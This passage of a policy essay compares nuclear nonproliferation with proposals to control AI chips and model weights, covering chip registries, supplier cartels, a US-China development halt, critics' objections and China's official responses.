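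1. Governments give each leading chip a unique identity and record its transfers in a registry. Reports from six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) would be enough to start.
2. Suppliers document who holds each chip, and auditors make random checks.
3. New chips must have security features, such as location checks or limits on how many can work together.
4. Members withhold leading chips from states that have not joined the agency.

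The first three phases would strengthen existing controls even without a treaty. The fourth would give importers a reason to accept oversight. Belfield expects this to work because chips go out of date within a few years, so a state cannot stockpile enough to stay competitive and must keep its suppliers' approval. Suppliers would take part because they would not want another country to become a "compute haven", where developers could escape safety rules.

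Only five suppliers would have to agree: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. That is fewer than the seven founders of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and the other four are American allies or partners. Taiwan could hardly sign an ordinary treaty, since most governments do not recognise it as a state, but it could apply the terms through its own export law.

Belfield thinks that China would probably stay out of the agency at first, because of its general rivalry with the United States, its objections to the chip controls and Western fears of espionage. Large importers such as Saudi Arabia might also resent the conditions. Belfield argues that the agreement would at least offer China a way to get chips, which the controls of the time did not. But China would have to accept inspections under rules written by American allies, and might see the agreement as closer to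 the Baruch Plan than to the NPT.

Access to chips has also become a weaker incentive to join a treaty. When Belfield wrote in 2024, most assessments held that smuggling was small and insignificant. Epoch AI has since estimated that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's computing power at the end of 2025. When the United States approved hundreds of thousands of H200s for China this year, Beijing held back most of the imports. A treaty that offers chips will not attract a government that is trying to do without foreign ones. The offer could work better on states that have no chip industry and want to build data centres.

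### The nonproliferation part of *Superintelligence Strategy*

Other proposals start from what the United States and China might both want. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a nonproliferation plan to withhold AI mainly from "rogue actors", meaning terrorists and small pariah states. For superpowers, it relies on deterrence, on the theory that each would sabotage any attempt by the other to dominate through AI.

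Compute security means treating advanced chips "like we treat enriched uranium". A seller would need a licence naming the chips, the recipient and any planned transfers. Buyers with a good record could be exempt if they reported every resale or move. Officials would visit data centres, watch them through tamper-evident cameras and confirm that chips declared obsolete had been destroyed. Chips could also have built-in licences and location checks.

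Information security covers model weights and research ideas. Hendrycks and colleagues want protection good enough to stop terrorists and ideologically motivated employees, but they consider it implausible to keep out a superpower. Doing so would take years and drive away foreign staff, and Chinese nationals make up more than a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies. They propose an international agreement never to publish the weights of a model as capable as an expert virologist.

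The third part, **AI security**, concerns hosted models. Developers would filter inputs and outputs, train models to refuse dangerous requests, and verify the identity of customers who need riskier abilities, such as virologists. Governments would test these safeguards. Developers would be partly liable by default if someone used their model to cause great harm, which would encourage them to keep improving the safeguards.

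Hendrycks and colleagues argue that China might track its own chips for the same reason that the United States wanted Russia to track its nuclear material. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States helped Russia secure that material because neither country would have gained from a theft. Cooperation between rivals on this basis is much closer to the politics of the NPT than a club of allies is, and neither superpower would have to accept a permanent disadvantage.

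However, tracking chips would hinder terrorists less than states, because a small group needs only a server or two to run a published model. The agreement on dangerous weights therefore matters more than the chip licences. It would mainly have to restrain Chinese companies, since they publish the strongest models. Beijing's draft export controls suggest that it might be willing to restrain them, though for its own reasons.

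### A halt led by Washington and Beijing

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a much more demanding plan, with the United States and China jointly in charge. It aims to stop development of AI that is much smarter than people at all mental tasks, possibly for decades. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but didn't enforce the halt elsewhere, they estimate that the next developer would probably take a couple of years to catch up.

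Their draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². It would also forbid anyone from keeping more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside a monitored site. At the speed assumed earlier, 16 H100s could pass the lower threshold in about 18 days but would need about five years to reach the upper one. Members would sell chips and chipmaking equipment only within the agreement.

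This plan comes closest to how the superpowers ran nuclear nonproliferation, but they kept their own bombs, while both leading states would have to go without the technology here. Scher and colleagues admit that the plan would give up beneficial AI, end the American lead and create some openings for authoritarian abuse, and that the political will does not yet exist.

### What recipients would get in return

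Nuclear suppliers offered buyers fuel, though the guarantee was weak. AI suppliers have not settled on an equivalent. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe 2024) borrows from President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech and proposes that the United States and its allies regulate their own leading developers, share AI's benefits widely and withhold essential inputs from states that do not take part. Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposes sorting countries into tiers, treating India, Israel and Poland better than the Biden administration did, and using chips as leverage in deals with unaligned states. CNAS (2025) proposes helping other countries get useful AI applications, partly so that fewer of them want leading computing power of their own.

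| Source | What a cooperating state would get |
|---|---|
| Belfield | Permission to import large numbers of leading chips |
| O'Keefe | A share of AI's benefits |
| Carnegie Endowment | Chips, on terms that vary by country |
| CNAS | AI applications and investment; secure data centres for Gulf partners |
| Scher and colleagues | Security, and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses |
| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | In one imagined US-Chinese deal, the previous generation of models or a payment from American growth |

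These offers differ in how dependent they leave the recipient. A state that receives chips can run what it likes for years, while one that receives applications has to trust the supplier to maintain access every day. The sudden loss of Fable 5 in June gave states reason to doubt that it will. Older models might be a reasonable compromise, because the supplier would keep its lead and the recipient could hold the weights. But recipients can already download Chinese models that are only months behind, so the supplier would have to offer something better.

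China is courting developing countries with its own AI proposals. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, presented a Global AI Governance Action Plan and proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, according to NIPP (2026). The Soviet Union also courted developing countries, but not with enrichment plants. If China offers open-weight models to the states that America refuses to supply, those states will have little reason to accept American conditions.

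### Whether AI has an input like fissile material

Critics of the nuclear comparison often begin with the material. A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and Horowitz and Kahn argue in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that suppliers cannot withhold any AI input as effectively. An export cartel works only if its members control something that nobody else can get without them. Horowitz and Kahn think chips fail this test because smugglers move them, Chinese companies may learn to make them, and better algorithms reduce the need for them.

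Advocates reply that making a leading chip requires several things that very few companies can supply. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) lists three companies that make high-bandwidth memory, one that makes EUV machines, and TSMC, which dominates advanced packaging. It concludes that governments could track every new chip from the factory and, in the worst case, stop production. It also considers secret factories infeasible for now, because a plant that makes leading chips is too large and complex. Two critics, Klyman and Piliero, accept part of this argument in *AI and the A-bomb* (*Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, 2024), where they count the need for finite physical inputs as a true similarity between bombs and large models.

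On algorithms, Hendrycks and colleagues cite analyses that found a correlation of over 95% between the computing used to train a model and its benchmark scores. The correlation could partly reflect better methods, because newer models tend to have those as well as more computing. Kimi K2.5, for example, matched Grok 4 with far less computing.

Horowitz and Kahn also make nuclear technology seem easier to control than it is. Many countries have uranium ore but no plant to enrich it, and Kemp thinks most of them could now build one. A leading chip is easier to withhold than a centrifuge. The objection is much stronger against finished weights, which anyone can copy. The chokepoints are also becoming less secure, since Chinese companies have begun to make high-bandwidth memory. A threat to stop all chip production is believable only if the United States and its allies would give up their own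 chips too.

### Whether civil and military AI can be separated

Klyman and Piliero argue that AI lacks the hard line between peaceful and military use that nuclear technology has. A power station can run without bomb-grade enrichment or reprocessing, which they say have no peaceful purpose. But an AI model that helps chemists find drugs could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent.

Enrichment and reprocessing also have civilian uses. France reprocesses spent fuel commercially, and some research reactors have used highly enriched uranium. Governments had to choose a threshold for enrichment, which they set at 20%, and advocates want to set similar thresholds for the computing power used in AI. Belfield points out that only five to ten companies can afford the largest training runs, so a high threshold would not affect anyone else. Another work in Hatz's review suggests designing AI systems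 so that inspectors can more easily distinguish permitted from restricted ones.

The danger from AI chips depends on how they are used, which a size threshold does not measure. Governments can control uranium by monitoring a few plants, without monitoring everyone who uses the electricity, but to control chips they would have to monitor the users. Governments therefore fall back on choosing which customers can buy chips.

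### Whether controls create new suppliers

Chatham House's main objection is that excluded countries adapt. DeepSeek released a strong model far more cheaply than its American competitors, and Huawei produced its Mate 60 Pro phone in 2023 despite export controls. Chatham House attributes DeepSeek's progress to better memory management and synthetic training data rather than the best chips, and expects developers to get around any single point of control.

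Belfield replies that these incentives already exist under the current controls, and that China is still years from making everything itself. Chatham House also concedes that the controls appear to limit Chinese companies' computing power. Nuclear suppliers faced the same problem and still benefited from the delay. Horowitz and Kahn accept that export controls give the supplier a window of time, and say the question is how to use it.

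The adaptation is more damaging in AI because China, by building its own chip industry, may become a second source for the whole world. Brazil's own enrichment plant was small and did not make it a major exporter. The closest nuclear parallel to China is Pakistan and the Khan network, which had a far smaller industry behind it.

Chatham House proposes several layers of control: limits on training, restrictions on who can use hosted models and how much, and identity checks for cloud customers. Evading all three seems harder than evading one when the models and chips are American, but none of these controls would apply to a Chinese model on Chinese chips.

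### Whether the cost is too high

Horowitz and Kahn note that nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, while AI could be useful in nearly every industry. Withholding AI could therefore cost far more than withholding enrichment did. The Carnegie Endowment warns that overly strict controls would cut American companies off from major markets and probably slow AI development.

Advocates answer that they want to withhold very little. Belfield cites an estimate that leading AI chips make up less than 1% of high-end chips and about one in 400,000 of all chips. These shares are a poor measure of what countries would lose, because most leading AI work runs on those few chips. A better reply is that a country without leading chips could still buy access to leading models. It would mostly lose independence, along with the income from running its own AI industry. This reply can't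 defend the halt proposed by Scher and colleagues, which would deny future models to everyone.

Horowitz and Kahn also argue that even one crude bomb transforms a state's position, whereas AI becomes more valuable by degrees. They present this as a reason to drop the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons, but it partly supports the case for withholding. A supplier of AI chips can tolerate leaks, because a rival with a tenth of the chips has less capacity than one with half. But AI is more like the bomb where a single model could help someone start an epidemic, and a supplier can't tolerate leaks there.

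The critics favour other measures. Horowitz and Kahn prefer standards bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization. Klyman and Piliero would restrict conduct, as Presidents Obama and Xi did in 2015 when they pledged not to steal intellectual property by hacking. They would also have the United States and China share safety technology, as the United States once shared the coded locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. States could adopt these measures and still withhold components, and sharing safety technology could build some of the trust that withholding needs.

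### Which parts of the comparison researchers accept

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. They broadly agree on some points and not on others:

| Part of the comparison | Common view in the works reviewed |
|---|---|
| Both technologies have civilian and military uses, and could do enormous harm | Accepted |
| US-Chinese competition in AI as a whole is an arms race | Mostly rejected, because AI is not a specific weapon |
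| Governments can control AI through physical inputs | Supported in several works, mainly for chips |
| Inspectors can verify AI as they verify nuclear material | Doubted for software; more hopeful for hardware |
| An "IAEA for AI" could copy the original | Mostly rejected, though many would borrow some of its functions |
| States agree on the danger, as they did after Hiroshima | Rejected |

Hatz included only works that engage closely with nuclear history and make recommendations, so the review probably leaves out people who think the comparison is useless. Even among writers who find it useful, the comparison supports controls on chips much better than controls on models. Hatz argues that it is still useful where the technologies differ, because we can also learn from failures such as the Baruch Plan. One study in the review concludes that the NPT became possible only when the superpowers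 were both vulnerable and both gained from limiting the spread of weapons. It argues that a similar AI agreement is unlikely until the major powers share an idea of what stability in AI would mean.

### What China says

China's government describes the American controls as an attack on its development. On 17 November, the day after the United States announced its rule on rented chips, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the rule typical economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Guo said the United States was stretching the idea of national security and interfering in China's trade with other countries. In June, the commerce ministry had accused the United States of disrupting the world's chip supply, according to Xinhua's *China says U.S. abuse of export controls disrupts global semiconductor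 industrial, supply* (2026).

The commerce ministry's response to the November rule left more room for talks. The ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, but it also hoped to settle the dispute through "consultation and cooperation", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Both outlets are state-run, so they reliably report the official position but not necessarily what officials think privately. Beijing proposed its own controls on AI technology in October, so it clearly objects to being the target of withholding rather than to withholding itself.

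Chinese executives have disagreed in public about how much the controls hurt. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. Ren Zhengfei, the founder of Huawei, told the *People's Daily* in 2025 that there was no need to worry about chips, because Huawei could make up for weaker ones by linking many together. Each had an interest in what he said, since Liang needed chips and Ren sells them. Beijing may accept some conditions in exchange for American chips if it believes Liang, but it has little reason to if it believes Ren.
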